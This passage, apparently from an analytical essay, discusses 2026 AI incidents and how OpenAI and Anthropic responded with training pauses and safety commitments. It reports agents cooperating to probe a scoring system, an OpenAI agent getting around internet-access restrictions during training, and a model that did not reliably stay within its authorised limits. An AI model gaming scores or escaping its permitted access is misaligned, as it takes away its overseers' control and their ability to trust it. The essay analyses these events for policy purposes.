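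These incidents showed that agents can cooperate on a large scale and that a company may not notice right away. They also blur the economists' distinction between learning in a laboratory and learning from use, because the harm came from tests and fell on outsiders. But the agents were trying to understand a scoring system, which is very different from trying to take over the world, and people did stop them.

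Both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted outside hacking tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. A week later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version of Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

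So evidence did lead to action, and faster than a skeptic might have predicted in February. But an if-then commitment is supposed to settle the response beforehand, and the companies seem to have decided on these pauses after each incident. Axios reported that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that the existing rules were inadequate. OpenAI also said that it would restart the training it stopped in September once it was confident in its extra safeguards. That leaves the decision to OpenAI, which loses money while it waits.

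OpenAI came closer to the conditional approach by defining a "critical" level for hacking in advance. When Astra reached that level, OpenAI applied safeguards as planned, restricting the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It still began releasing a limited version to customers two days later.

The year's events are therefore some reason to raise *q* for dangers that cause embarrassing public incidents and that a company can address by stopping for a few weeks. They give much less reason to raise it for a danger that appears only in ambiguous test results and would take years of restraint by every developer to address. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Later that month President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors,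 but the Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court.
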